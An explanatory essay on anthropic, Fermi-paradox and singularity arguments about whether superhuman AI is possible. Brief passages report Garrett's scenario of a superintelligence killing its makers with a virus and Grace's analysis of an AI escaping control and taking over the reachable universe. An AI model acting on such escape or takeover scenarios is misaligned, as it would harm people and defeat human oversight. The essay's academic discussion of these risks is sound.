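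Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, let *f* be the share of civilisations that eventually become large, and *R* the number of times more people a large one has. The chance of finding yourself in a civilisation that hasn't become large is then

1 ÷ [1 + f(R − 1)]

Suppose you start by treating every value of *f* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Our own civilisation then has a 50% chance of becoming large. The update lowers this to about 1 ÷ ln *R*, where ln is the natural logarithm, which is 7% if *R* is a million and 5% if *R* is a billion. The fall is surprisingly small because the update leaves each tenfold range of *f* about equally likely. A share between 1 in 10 and 1 is about as probable as one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and these high values keep the average up.

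The result depends heavily on the chance of survival you assume at the start. If civilisations face three independent threats, and you know nothing about how many survive each one, that chance is 12.5%. With *R* at a billion, Gerig and colleagues' formula reduces it to about 0.07%. Adding the self-indication assumption (SIA) cancels the reduction, and Gerig and his two colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to add it.

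The same formula applies to Pereira's argument. Suppose that a species which builds AI++ ends up with a million times as much experience as one that doesn't, and that you begin with no idea how many species build it. Finding yourself human then lowers the chance that we will build it from 50% to about 7%. That still supports Pereira's "probably not", but 7% is far higher than one in a million. Only someone already confident that a sizeable share of species build AI++ would face a conflict as severe as Olum's.

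### One obstacle for both, or a faulty rule

If the sampling rule is right, something probably stops most civilisations from growing large. Pereira accepts the conclusion that AI++ is rare throughout the universe, whereas Olum takes the equivalent result about large civilisations as a sign of a mistake somewhere. But anyone who uses the rule for one question should use it for both, and doing so affects which obstacle is most plausible.

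If AI++ were too hard to build, ordinary people could still fill galaxies, and we would still have to explain why we aren't among them. If interstellar travel were impossible, that would explain why we live on one planet, but not why we aren't AI++s, which could outweigh us without leaving the Solar System. Extinction soon after our stage would explain both facts. So would the difficulty of building AI++, if nobody can colonise a galaxy without it. Together, the two arguments therefore make extinction look more likely than Pereira's does alone.

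Alternatively, the rule may be wrong. In *Are We Typical?*, Hartle and Srednicki (2007) compare a theory on which Jupiter's atmosphere contains far more intelligent beings than Earth with a theory on which it contains none. They think it would be absurd to reject the first theory just because it makes humans untypical. We were not picked at random from the inhabitants of the Solar System, and they call it the selection fallacy to calculate as if we had been. On their view, a universe full of galaxy-wide civilisations fits our evidence as long as it also contains a civilisation like ours. If they are right, premise 3 of Pereira's argument has no support.

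Defenders of sampling reply that the probabilities describe what we don't know, so nobody needs to have been picked at random. Bostrom gave this reply about the prisoners in coloured cells, and *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) defends sampling in the same way.

Olum also argues that science needs some rule of this kind. When he wrote, physicists had not yet detected the Higgs particle, but they had ruled out a mass of 75 GeV (about 80 times that of a proton), because their accelerators would have produced many Higgs particles of that mass. But production is a matter of chance, so in an infinite universe some unlucky civilisation would see none even if the mass were 75 GeV. The experiments rule out that mass only if we assume that we are probably not that civilisation. Hartle and Srednicki accept that our data cannot distinguish between two theories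 if both make it certain that the data occur somewhere. In an infinite universe, that would protect almost any theory from refutation.

This shows that we need to treat ourselves as typical of *some* group, but the group could be narrower than Olum's. He asks why we should leave out people in galaxy-wide civilisations but include people who have found the Higgs. One possible reason is that physicists who ran the same experiment and found the particle had the same evidence as us until the result came in, whereas someone born into a galaxy-wide civilisation never did. If we treated ourselves as typical only of people who once shared our evidence, physicists could still rule out theories, but neither Olum's puzzle nor Pereira's argument would arise.

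## What the absence of visible alien machines shows

Olum's puzzle concerns distant people we might have been, whether or not we could see them. An older puzzle is why we see no sign of aliens. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" He thought that with so many stars in the galaxy, somebody else should have arisen and left a trace by now. Superhuman AI makes the puzzle harder, because machines would cope with interstellar travel much better than people would.

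Someone who thinks that superhuman AI is never built can use this silence as evidence:

1. If superhuman AI were feasible, some older civilisation in our galaxy would have built it.
2. At least one of those machines would have spread from star to star.
3. It would have had time to reach our part of the galaxy.
4. It would have changed what it reached in ways we could see.
5. We see nothing of the kind, so superhuman AI is probably not feasible.

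The economist Robin Hanson defends steps 2 and 4, though not the conclusion. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) points out that a civilisation can spread even if nearly everyone in it prefers to stay at home, because a few willing colonists are enough. Even people who only wanted to live in virtual reality would want more matter and energy for their computers. He thought self-copying machine intelligences weighing less than a kilogram might be crossing space within a few centuries, and that they would rearrange whatever they found to suit themselves, for instance by surrounding stars with solar collectors.

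As for step 3, *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) says that a civilisation could spread through the galaxy in 1 to 100 million years. The galaxy's disk is about 10 billion years old, roughly 100 times as long as the slowest expansion would take.

### What astronomers have looked for

The best evidence comes from our own solar system. Hanson notes that nobody has taken Jupiter apart or used up the asteroid belt, though a small colony among the asteroids could be hard to detect. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) argues that we could not have missed an ancient colonisation of the solar system's planets.

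Further away, astronomers look for Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that surround a star and collect its light. A sphere that uses starlight has to get rid of the energy as heat, so the star should look normal in visible light and too bright in the infrared. In 2024, astronomers in Project Hephaistos reported that they had examined about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light years) and found seven that fitted this description. All were small red stars, and their extra infrared light matched what a structure would emit if it intercepted between 7% and 17% of the star's output.

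Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, found that the stars were ordinary. Young stars often have warm dust around them, but these showed no sign of youth, and the data did not clearly explain their excess infrared light. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth paper, reported James Webb Space Telescope observations of two of the seven stars. In both cases the infrared light comes from a distant galaxy that happens to lie almost exactly behind the star. At a wavelength of 15 micrometres, one of the stars supplies only about 2% of the light that the search had attributed to it.

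The original search used an infrared telescope whose images were too blurred to separate the stars from these galaxies. The search team had considered such alignments and judged that they would explain few of the candidates. Zackrisson and colleagues consider that estimate risky because it counted only the 200,000 stars that the telescope had detected at the relevant wavelengths, and some of those may have been detectable only because a galaxy was adding its light. They think it entirely possible that faint, dusty galaxies account for all seven candidates. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) reports radio sources beside three of the other five, which also suggests galaxies.

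Five million stars are about one in 20,000 of the galaxy's stars. If a civilisation had surrounded every star it could reach, even this sample would very probably have included some of its work. But the search could easily miss a civilisation that occupied a few thousand stars on the far side of the galaxy, and it could also miss machines that use little of a star's light. An earlier Hephaistos study looked out to 5,000 parsecs, but Zackrisson and colleagues describe its limits as relatively weak except for spheres that cover most of their star, because natural dust can look like the thinner ones. The surveys are therefore strong evidence against machines that have taken over the galaxy's starlight, but only weak evidence against machines that use less of it.

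### The Great Filter

Hanson attributes the absence of visible aliens to a Great Filter, the combination of barriers that keeps dead matter from becoming a civilisation visible across space. He lists nine stages, from a suitable star system, through the first self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled animals and tool use, to our present position and finally an expansion into space. He estimates that we should have noticed an expansion from any of about a billion trillion (10^21) stars. None seems to have produced one, so at least one of the transitions must be far harder than it looks.

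If the hard steps are behind us, the silence is no reason to worry, but if they lie ahead, something will probably stop us too. Hanson therefore thinks that finding extraterrestrial life would probably be bad news. It would show that some of the early steps are easy, so more of the filter would lie in later ones.

Hanson argues in a later post, *Beware future filters*, that if even 10% of the filter, measured logarithmically, lies ahead of us, we have less than a 1% chance of starting a wave of colonisation. With 10^21 stars and no expansions, the filter must reduce the odds that a star produces one by at least 21 factors of ten. A tenth of that is 2.1 factors of ten, or about 1 chance in 126.

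The impossibility of superhuman AI could be part of this filter, but Hanson's argument doesn't require intelligent machines. He thought slow, self-sufficient starships carrying people would already be nearly feasible if we were rich enough to build them. The impossibility of superhuman AI could therefore explain the silence only if biological creatures can't spread without such AI.

### How silence divides its support

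The absence of visible alien machines supports every hypothesis that predicts it, in proportion to how strongly each one predicts it. Suppose you apply Bayes's rule to six possibilities, using invented starting figures.

| What is true of the galaxy | Before | Chance of silence | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations like ours almost never arise | 30% | 100% | 46% |
| They often arise, but die out before they can spread | 10% | 100% | 15% |
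| They last, but nobody can build superhuman AI | 10% | 50% | 8% |
| They build it, but the machines stay at home or don't show | 15% | 100% | 23% |
| The machines expand visibly, but too far away for us to have seen them yet | 5% | 100% | 8% |
| The machines expand visibly and have had time to reach us | 30% | 1% | less than 1% |

The absence of visible alien activity nearly rules out the last possibility, but it also lowers the probability that superhuman AI is impossible, from 10% to 8%. If such AI were impossible, civilisations might still have spread and been seen, whereas under four of the other possibilities we would certainly see nothing.

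Superhuman AI is also impossible in some of the worlds in the first two rows, although something else explains the silence there. If it is impossible in a sixth of those worlds, the same share as in the other four rows combined, the overall probability that it is impossible rises from 17% to 18%. If instead no civilisation could ever spread without such machines, the 50% in the third row becomes 100%, and the overall probability rises from 17% to 24%. That increase is evidence that superhuman AI is impossible, but it is far too weak to justify believing so.

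A sceptic could start with different prior probabilities, for instance by assigning a very low one to the idea that civilisations are rare. But other explanations could still account for the absence of visible alien machines. To treat that absence as strong evidence that superhuman AI is impossible, the sceptic has to argue against each of these explanations separately.

### Is AI itself the filter?

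In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the radio astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) argues that AI might end civilisations. He reasons that AI develops quickly because it depends mostly on computation, while settling other planets is slow because it involves energy, materials and human bodies. A civilisation therefore faces the dangers of AI while it still lives on one planet and has nowhere else to recover.

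He estimates the consequences with the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fractions that go on to produce planets, life and technology, and then by the number of years, L, for which a civilisation communicates. With optimistic values for the uncertain fractions, the number of civilisations communicating in our galaxy at any time is about

N ≈ 0.01 × L

If AI ends technological civilizations after 100 to 200 years, N, the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy, is 1 or 2, so it is unsurprising that radio searches have found no one.

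An AI capable of destroying its makers may also be capable of replacing them. Garrett suggests that a superintelligence might regard biological creatures as a nuisance and release a virus to kill them. The virus would leave the machines unharmed and free to use the planet's resources. Garrett also says that a post-biological civilisation would be especially well adapted to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. By his own equation, a few such survivors would be enough to undermine the explanation. If one civilisation in a thousand left behind detectable machines that lasted a billion years, the average L would be about a million years, and N would be 10,000.

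Garrett describes one disaster that would end both kinds of civilisation, a nuclear war that starts because AI weapons make decisions too fast for anyone to stop them. This avoids the problem of machines outliving their makers, but such a war would have to happen in nearly every civilisation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) observe in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% would leave the puzzle almost as it was. Even if nearly all of them did, this would show only that civilisations tend to kill themselves with cruder systems first, not that superhuman AI is impossible.

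### Machines that stay quiet, and machines without minds

Popov (2026) takes a gentler view, in which AI acts as a "rationality filter". He argues that people want to conquer space partly for prestige, a motive that a rational machine would lack. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts the point about prestige but replies that what is rational depends on one's goals. A machine that wanted to preserve knowledge, or to avoid losing everything in one disaster, would have good reason to send copies elsewhere, and could do so with small probes and archives that nobody would notice from another star. On this view, a civilisation with both AI and automated industry will almost certainly expand, and silence shows only that its expansion is discreet.

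If that is right, the silence is hardly evidence against superhuman AI. But the explanation works only if *every* machine is discreet. Hanson argues that colonists who use more of the available resources outcompete those who use less, so a single lineage could spread visibly even if all the others held back. *The Sustainability Solution* offers a different reason for restraint, which is that exponential growth may be unsustainable for any civilisation. But even very slow growth would fill a galaxy in a billion years, and a lineage could grow in bursts with long pauses between them.

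*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) draws a conclusion about consciousness instead. It suggests that civilisations die out because their populations shrink, and that their machines don't carry on without them because machines never become conscious and so remain tools. Otherwise, it argues, we would see them colonising the galaxy.

This inference depends on the premise that only a conscious machine would colonise anything. A probe must be competent to mine an asteroid, build two copies of itself and launch them, but nothing in that task obviously requires conscious experience. It could continue for millions of years after its makers died out. Silence is therefore at most evidence about what machines do, because an unconscious superhuman AI that expanded would be as visible as a conscious one.

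### Why an empty sky may be no surprise

The argument from silence assumes we had good reason to expect other civilizations. Sandberg and colleagues think this expectation comes from mishandling uncertainty. People who use the Drake equation usually choose a single best guess for each factor and multiply the guesses together, as if they were certain of each one.

They illustrate the mistake with an invented galaxy of 100 billion stars, where a civilisation arises at a star only if nine conditions are met. If your best guess is that each condition has a probability of 0.1, the chance for one star is one in a billion. You would then expect 100 civilisations, and the probability of finding none would be about 4 in 10^44.

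But suppose you don't know the nine probabilities, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The average is still 0.1, so the expected number of civilisations is still 100, yet the galaxy is now empty 21% of the time. If several of the nine are very small, their product is tiny, and average values for the rest can't make up for that. The expected number stays at 100 because a few combinations of high values produce galaxies with thousands of civilisations.

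Sandberg and colleagues then apply this to published estimates. They draw a value for each term at random, multiply the values, and repeat this many times. The median result is 100 civilisations in our galaxy, but 30% of the results are below one, and 10% are so low that we would be alone in the observable universe. They argue that the true uncertainty is larger, because the chance that life starts on a suitable planet could lie anywhere in a range of about 200 orders of magnitude.

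This strengthens the first row of the table, which is the least informative about machines. If nobody else exists, then nobody else has tried to build superhuman AI, so the silence is no evidence about whether an attempt would succeed.

Seeing no alien machines could be unsurprising even if expanding machines are fairly common in the universe. Hanson and several co-authors explain how in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). "Loud" aliens expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, and the paper calls those in its model "grabby". The paper argues that, on most assumptions about how evolution works, humanity has appeared implausibly early in the history of the universe. Grabby aliens would explain this, since they eventually fill the universe and leave no room for later civilisations. Any civilisation that sees an empty sky must therefore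 arise before grabby aliens reach it.

We may also get little warning. Suppose machines set out from a billion light years away at 90% of the speed of light. For the first billion years we see nothing, because the light from their departure hasn't reached us. The machines arrive about 110 million years after that light does, so we could see them coming for only the last tenth of their travel time. At 10% of the speed of light, they would be visible for 9 billion years before they arrived. This explanation for why we see no machines therefore works much better if the machines are fast, and a superhuman AI would presumably be good at building fast ones.

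The model still requires such aliens to be rare enough that none started in our own galaxy long ago. Its evidence that they exist is that we seem to have appeared early, which is surprising only if we expected to be typical in some way. Those who reject that kind of reasoning in Pereira's argument have less reason to accept it here, but they can still accept that fast, distant machines could exist without our having seen them.

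### Grace's argument that the filter is ahead

The rarity of life is a reassuring explanation for the absence of visible alien machines, because it means we have already passed the filter, the step that stops most planets from producing a visible civilisation. Grace (2010) argued in *SIA doomsday* that people who accept the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) can't rely on this explanation, because SIA favours hypotheses on which many civilisations reach our stage.

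Two hypotheses about a large region of space show how this works. On the early-filter hypothesis, only one planet reaches our stage, and its inhabitants go on to fill the region. On the late-filter hypothesis, a million planets reach our stage, but only one of those civilisations goes on to fill the region. Suppose the expansion has not yet begun on either hypothesis, so both predict an empty sky. SIA multiplies the odds in favour of the late filter by a million, because that hypothesis puts a million times as many people in our situation. Someone who began at 9 to 1 in favour of the early filter would end at about 111,000 to 1 in favour of the late filter. On the late-filter hypothesis, our chance of filling the region is one in a million.

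In a companion post, *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Grace applied this argument to machines. If we build an AI that escapes our control and takes over the reachable universe, our star will have passed the whole Great Filter. This can happen only if the entire filter is already behind us, which SIA gives us reason to doubt, so such a takeover is much less likely than it seemed. She added that the silence makes it somewhat less likely even without SIA, because a large total filter is evidence for larger barriers before and after our stage.

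A follower of the Self-Indication Assumption who is unpersuaded by Pereira's argument may still have to doubt that vast machine civilisations are coming, because we see no alien ones in the sky rather than because we are human. Grace also notes that under the Self-Sampling Assumption, if the reference class includes AIs, we should strongly expect no AI takeover, which is close to Pereira's conclusion. We should strongly expect a takeover if the class includes only humans, because it would end the human race early and so make our early birth rank unsurprising.

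Her argument concerns machines that expand into space, so it doesn't lower the probability of a superhuman AI that runs laboratories on Earth and never leaves. It also doesn't show that expanding machines would break any physical law. The late filter could be war or some obstacle to interstellar travel that no intelligence can overcome.

*SIA won't doom you*, by an early supporter who changed his mind, objects that arguments about the filter depend on time and that we know roughly how old the galaxy is. Perhaps conditions became suitable only recently, and a million civilisations are now at our stage and about to expand. That would explain the empty sky without a late filter. SIA favours this hypothesis as strongly as it favours a late filter, and the hypothesis gives us no reason to expect failure. But it needs the kind of exact timing that was also a problem for Ćirković's reply to Olum.

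Shulman and Bostrom raise a more radical objection, that the simulation argument arguably makes Grace's conclusion moot, because a civilisation that filled its region of space could simulate far more people like us than all the unsimulated planets contain. Shulman and Bostrom do accept that SIA at first seems to favour late filters, so strongly that even a 0.1% initial credence in one could displace the idea that intelligence is rare. They also suggest that someone who follows SIA but already thinks interstellar travel is impossible has less reason to doubt AI in particular, because the impossibility of travel would explain the silence.

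In the example above, suppose the one expanding civilisation ran a trillion simulations of a planet at our stage. A trillion planets' worth of people would then be in our situation, compared with a million on the late-filter hypothesis without simulations, so SIA would favour the expanding civilisation by a million to one. On this view we are almost certainly simulated, so the empty sky is part of the simulation and is weak evidence about how many machines exist outside it. Shulman and Bostrom add that SIA would then favour the feasibility of advanced AI, because such technology would make it easier to produce very large simulated populations. We might still never build advanced AI ourselves, since whoever runs the simulation might switch it off first.

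## The view that superhuman AI is possible: the brain as proof and the routes beyond it

If the brain does our thinking, the laws of physics allow human-level intelligence, because at least one arrangement of matter produces it. A human brain is about 1.4 kilograms of ordinary matter and runs on about 20 watts, less than an old-fashioned light bulb. Anyone who says that no physical system can think as well as a person has to explain human thinking some other way.

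This existence proof doesn't establish that superhuman AI is possible. It shows that living tissue can produce intelligence but not that a digital computer can, so Penrose could accept it without changing his mind about computers. It also doesn't show that people will ever find a design that works. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion can release energy, and physicists worked out how in the 1930s, but nobody has built a fusion power station that supplies the public with electricity. Finally, the brain proves only that human-level intelligence is possible, so the claim that something could be more intelligent than we are needs a separate argument.

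### Three premises

Chalmers argues for AI++ in three steps:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers allows centuries for "before long" and decades for "soon after". Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters", so a disaster, a ban or a loss of interest could prevent AI++ without making the argument wrong. One can therefore accept both this argument and Pereira's by concluding that a defeater will probably stop us. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines won't want to take the next step, or will stop others from taking it.

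Chalmers's main support for the first premise is brain emulation, simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey laws like those of every other organ, that we will in time be able to emulate it, and that the emulation will count as human-level AI because it will behave much as a person does. He also argues from the fact that evolution produced us. But in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to commentators, he gives that argument a secondary role, partly because Shulman and Bostrom had pointed out that we may owe our existence to extraordinary luck.

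Someone who believes that a non-physical mind steers the brain could deny that the brain is a machine. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is not physical, but sees little reason to think it affects behaviour in a way we couldn't emulate.

The claim that we will be able to emulate a brain is easier to doubt. Landgrebe and Smith are surely right that nobody will measure the starting state of every particle in a brain, so emulation is realistic only if most of that detail doesn't matter. There is some reason to think it doesn't. Heat jostles the brain's molecules, cells die, and body temperature varies a little each day, yet people go on thinking in much the same way, so thinking can't depend on the exact position of every molecule. It may still depend on a great deal of what happens inside each neuron, and nobody knows how much.

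Biologists published a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the nematode C. elegans in 1986. In 2024 a large collaboration published one for the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's. A wiring diagram also doesn't show how each connection changes as the animal learns. Chalmers expects good simulations of individual cells and their connections by the end of this century. He allows another century for whatever else in the brain matters to intelligence, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He calls these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". But the first premise doesn't depend on them, because engineers might reach human-level AI sooner by another route, such as machine learning.

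### Methods that people can improve

The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children.

Brain emulation has the same limitation. Suppose engineers have a rough emulation of a particular chemist. As they improve its accuracy, it makes fewer mistakes that the chemist wouldn't make. A perfect emulation would be exactly as good as the chemist, so accuracy alone can't make it better than the original.

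Writing a program, evolving one or training one is more promising, because programs nearly always have room for improvement. Engineers who have trained a human-level network can try a better learning rule, a larger network or longer training. A machine that learns only to imitate people resembles an emulation, since a perfect imitation of a chemist is no better than the chemist. But engineers can also reward a machine for succeeding, for instance when its proof passes a checker. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess only by playing against itself, and it soon beat one of the strongest chess programs of the time, which was already better than any human. This shows that a learning method need not stop at human level, though chess is far simpler than chemistry and the same approach may not work everywhere.

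The premise still holds if emulation comes first, as long as emulation then leads to an extendible method. Researchers could study an emulated brain in far more detail than a living one, try changes, and undo those that didn't help. When the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit, Chalmers answered that getting from human-level AI to AI+ takes only a small extension.

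### Is the human level a ceiling?

The second premise would also fail if human beings were about as intelligent as anything can be. Chalmers doubts this, because it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the limit. In reply to McDermott, Chalmers adds that it would be odd if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also close to the maximum possible.

The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can't create a machine of a more powerful computational class, and so can't lead to AI++. Chalmers replies that AI++ needn't belong to a more powerful class. If human brains are equivalent to ordinary computers, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class, and nothing suggests Einstein is at the top of it.

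The brain also has to meet requirements unrelated to thinking. A baby's head must fit through its mother's pelvis, and an adult's brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Engineers don't face either restriction, and their materials differ greatly from neurons. The figures below are approximate.

| | Human brain | Electronic computer |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | up to 120 metres a second | 200 million metres a second |
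| Rate of operation | a few hundred signals a second from a busy neuron | several billion clock ticks a second |
| Size | 1.3 litres | up to a large building |
| Memory | about 100 trillion connections between neurons | as many drives as the owner can afford |
| Copying | no known method, and about 20 years to raise and train another person | about two hours to send 100 trillion bytes over a fast link |

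These figures compare only the materials that brains and computers are made of. A neuron does more with each signal than a transistor does in one tick, and the brain's neurons all work at once. But the difference in signal speed alone could allow a machine to be much larger or faster than a brain. A signal takes about 1.5 thousandths of a second to cross 15 centimetres of brain along a fast nerve fibre. In that time, a signal in an optical fibre travels 300 kilometres. A machine 300 kilometres across could therefore send signals from one side to the other in the same time as a brain, and a machine that ran a thousand times faster could still be 300 metres across.

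The brain also uses far more energy than the physical minimum for its computation. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which depends on temperature. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. The connections in a brain pass on perhaps 10^15 signals a second. Even if each signal required a thousand erasures, the brain would be using several thousand times the minimum.

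All this makes it hard to believe that physics sets a limit on intelligence just above the human brain, but engineers would still have to work out how to turn spare speed or energy into better thinking.

### A thousand times faster

Suppose engineers emulate our chemist's brain and run the emulation a thousand times faster than the original. It would do a year's thinking in just under nine hours and a forty-year career's worth in about two weeks. It could read everything published in its field over a weekend and check each calculation many times within minutes.

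The rest of the world doesn't speed up, though. When someone takes ten seconds to answer a question, the emulation waits for what seems like nearly three hours, and when cells take three weeks to grow in a dish, it waits for what seems like 57 years. If a research project normally takes ten months of thinking and two months of laboratory work, the emulation finishes the thinking in about seven hours but still needs the two months. Thinking a thousand times faster therefore makes the whole project only about six times as fast.

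The emulation also has no ideas that the chemist couldn't have had. It could beat anybody in its field on a task with a deadline, but without a deadline it is as good as she is. Engineers could make a hundred copies and have each spend a lifetime on a different subject, and together the copies would learn far more than any one person could. But if the chemist has no talent for poetry, the copy that studies poetry might still write it badly after forty years.

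In his original paper, Chalmers doesn't count greater speed alone as greater intelligence. In the later one, he imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years with hundreds of geniuses, and thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. Such a being could do all the project's thinking in a second. But the project spent most of its money on factories to produce uranium and plutonium, which nobody could have built in a second, however fast they thought.

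### From AI+ to AI++

The third premise is the least secure. Chalmers imagines a series of machines, each of which designs the next. His proportionality thesis assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence grows by a factor of 1.1^n after *n* generations. After 49 generations it passes a hundred times the starting level, which is his example of what might count as AI++.

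He accepts that returns might diminish instead. Suppose the first generation gains 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Then the total gain is

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

The series of machines never gets more than 21% beyond its starting point. If it starts at the level of the most intelligent human, it produces AI+ but never AI++.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh uses this kind of possibility to argue against runaway growth in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He adds that being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it. Roman Yampolskiy replies in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that Chalmers openly assumes the proportionality thesis, which is true but doesn't give us a reason to believe the thesis.

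A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks gave him a good test of the thesis. If a "superteacher" taught better than anyone alive, they could train even better teachers, because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching. The result would be a "teaching explosion", which hardly anybody expects. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains have limits. Machine design may be different, because a designer can change the machine's equivalent of a brain, but someone has to show that the difference is large enough.

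### Five objections to explosive growth

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that nobody has shown that self-improving machines will get smarter at an accelerating rate until they are many times more intelligent than we are. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level. In an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis "implausible". In the published version he calls them "undersupported", which is a weaker charge, since a claim can lack support and still be true.

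Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years, and if it doubled every two years, the increase would take twenty. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, it takes less than 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim of growth this fast needs very strong evidence, because rapid growth often stops. A famous model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, whereas the projections he cites level off at about 11 billion.

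His next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but they had to spend more and more on research because its productivity fell by a factor of 18. Replacing human researchers with machines doesn't replenish the supply of easy ideas.

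Bottlenecks could also slow growth. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process enormously and can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. This limit applies to the chemist's work with her cells, and it will also apply to machines that design chips, because somebody still has to mine materials and build factories.

Thorstad then points out that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that circuits overheat, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These are real limits on one way of building computers, but they don't show that human brains are anywhere near the best that physics allows.

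Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Across chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but he doubts that computers became that much more intelligent.

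It is reasonable to doubt that, but whether growth is linear depends on the scale. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds of winning. Chalmers argues more generally that a growth argument that works on one measure of intelligence will fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Neither side can say whether intelligence is exploding until they agree on how to measure it.

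### What he says about Chalmers and Bostrom

To defend the proportionality thesis, Chalmers observes that Turing was only somewhat better at design than the average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas had not yet been used up, so it doesn't show that returns will stay high over many generations. He also objects that intelligence is not the same as skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

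Bostrom's argument uses a formula:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve. Suppose the machine improves itself, so that the effort is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, the rate of growth is proportional to *I*², and intelligence becomes infinite in finite time.

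Bostrom supports falling recalcitrance by supposing that machines have doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad is clearly right to answer that the effort wasn't constant, as the 18-fold fall in research productivity shows, and that doubling a chip's capacity doesn't double a machine's intelligence. But by the same formula, he would need to be wrong about very little for machines to keep improving. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, growth is linear, which is not an explosion but eventually passes any given level.

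Bostrom also suggests that a machine could improve quickly by absorbing a huge library, such as the Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has that library, and our progress with it has been limited. But no single person has read it all, and a machine that had read and understood all of it would know things that no individual expert knows, which might well make it superhuman, though not godlike.

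### The replies

Growth can accelerate even as new ideas get harder to find, if the number of researchers rises faster than the difficulty. Suppose each doubling of a machine's ability takes 40% more research than the last, but also doubles the amount of research that machines do in a month. Each doubling then takes 70% as long as the one before (1.4 ÷ 2). If the first takes a year, ten of them take a little over three years. But if each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, each takes 1.5 times as long, and ten of them take more than a century. Under these assumptions, progress speeds up only if the research needed for each doubling grows by a factor of less than two.

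*Rebooting the singularity*, a draft paper by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and the researcher Tom Davidson, uses a model of this general kind. They combine the evidence on machine learning into a number that is above 1 if progress speeds up. One estimate they rely on has a 90% interval from 0.82 to 2.42, which includes values below 1, so progress could still slow down. They also argue that a weaker version of the singularity hypothesis is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety.

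The model in *Rebooting the singularity* assumes that doubling effective computing power roughly doubles the number of researchers. In discussion of the paper, one critic objected that copies of one machine would all have the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini asked him to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker candidates. The critic agreed that a few more Avas would help, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory". He is probably right about very large numbers of copies, but they might still do a great deal of research before this became a serious problem.

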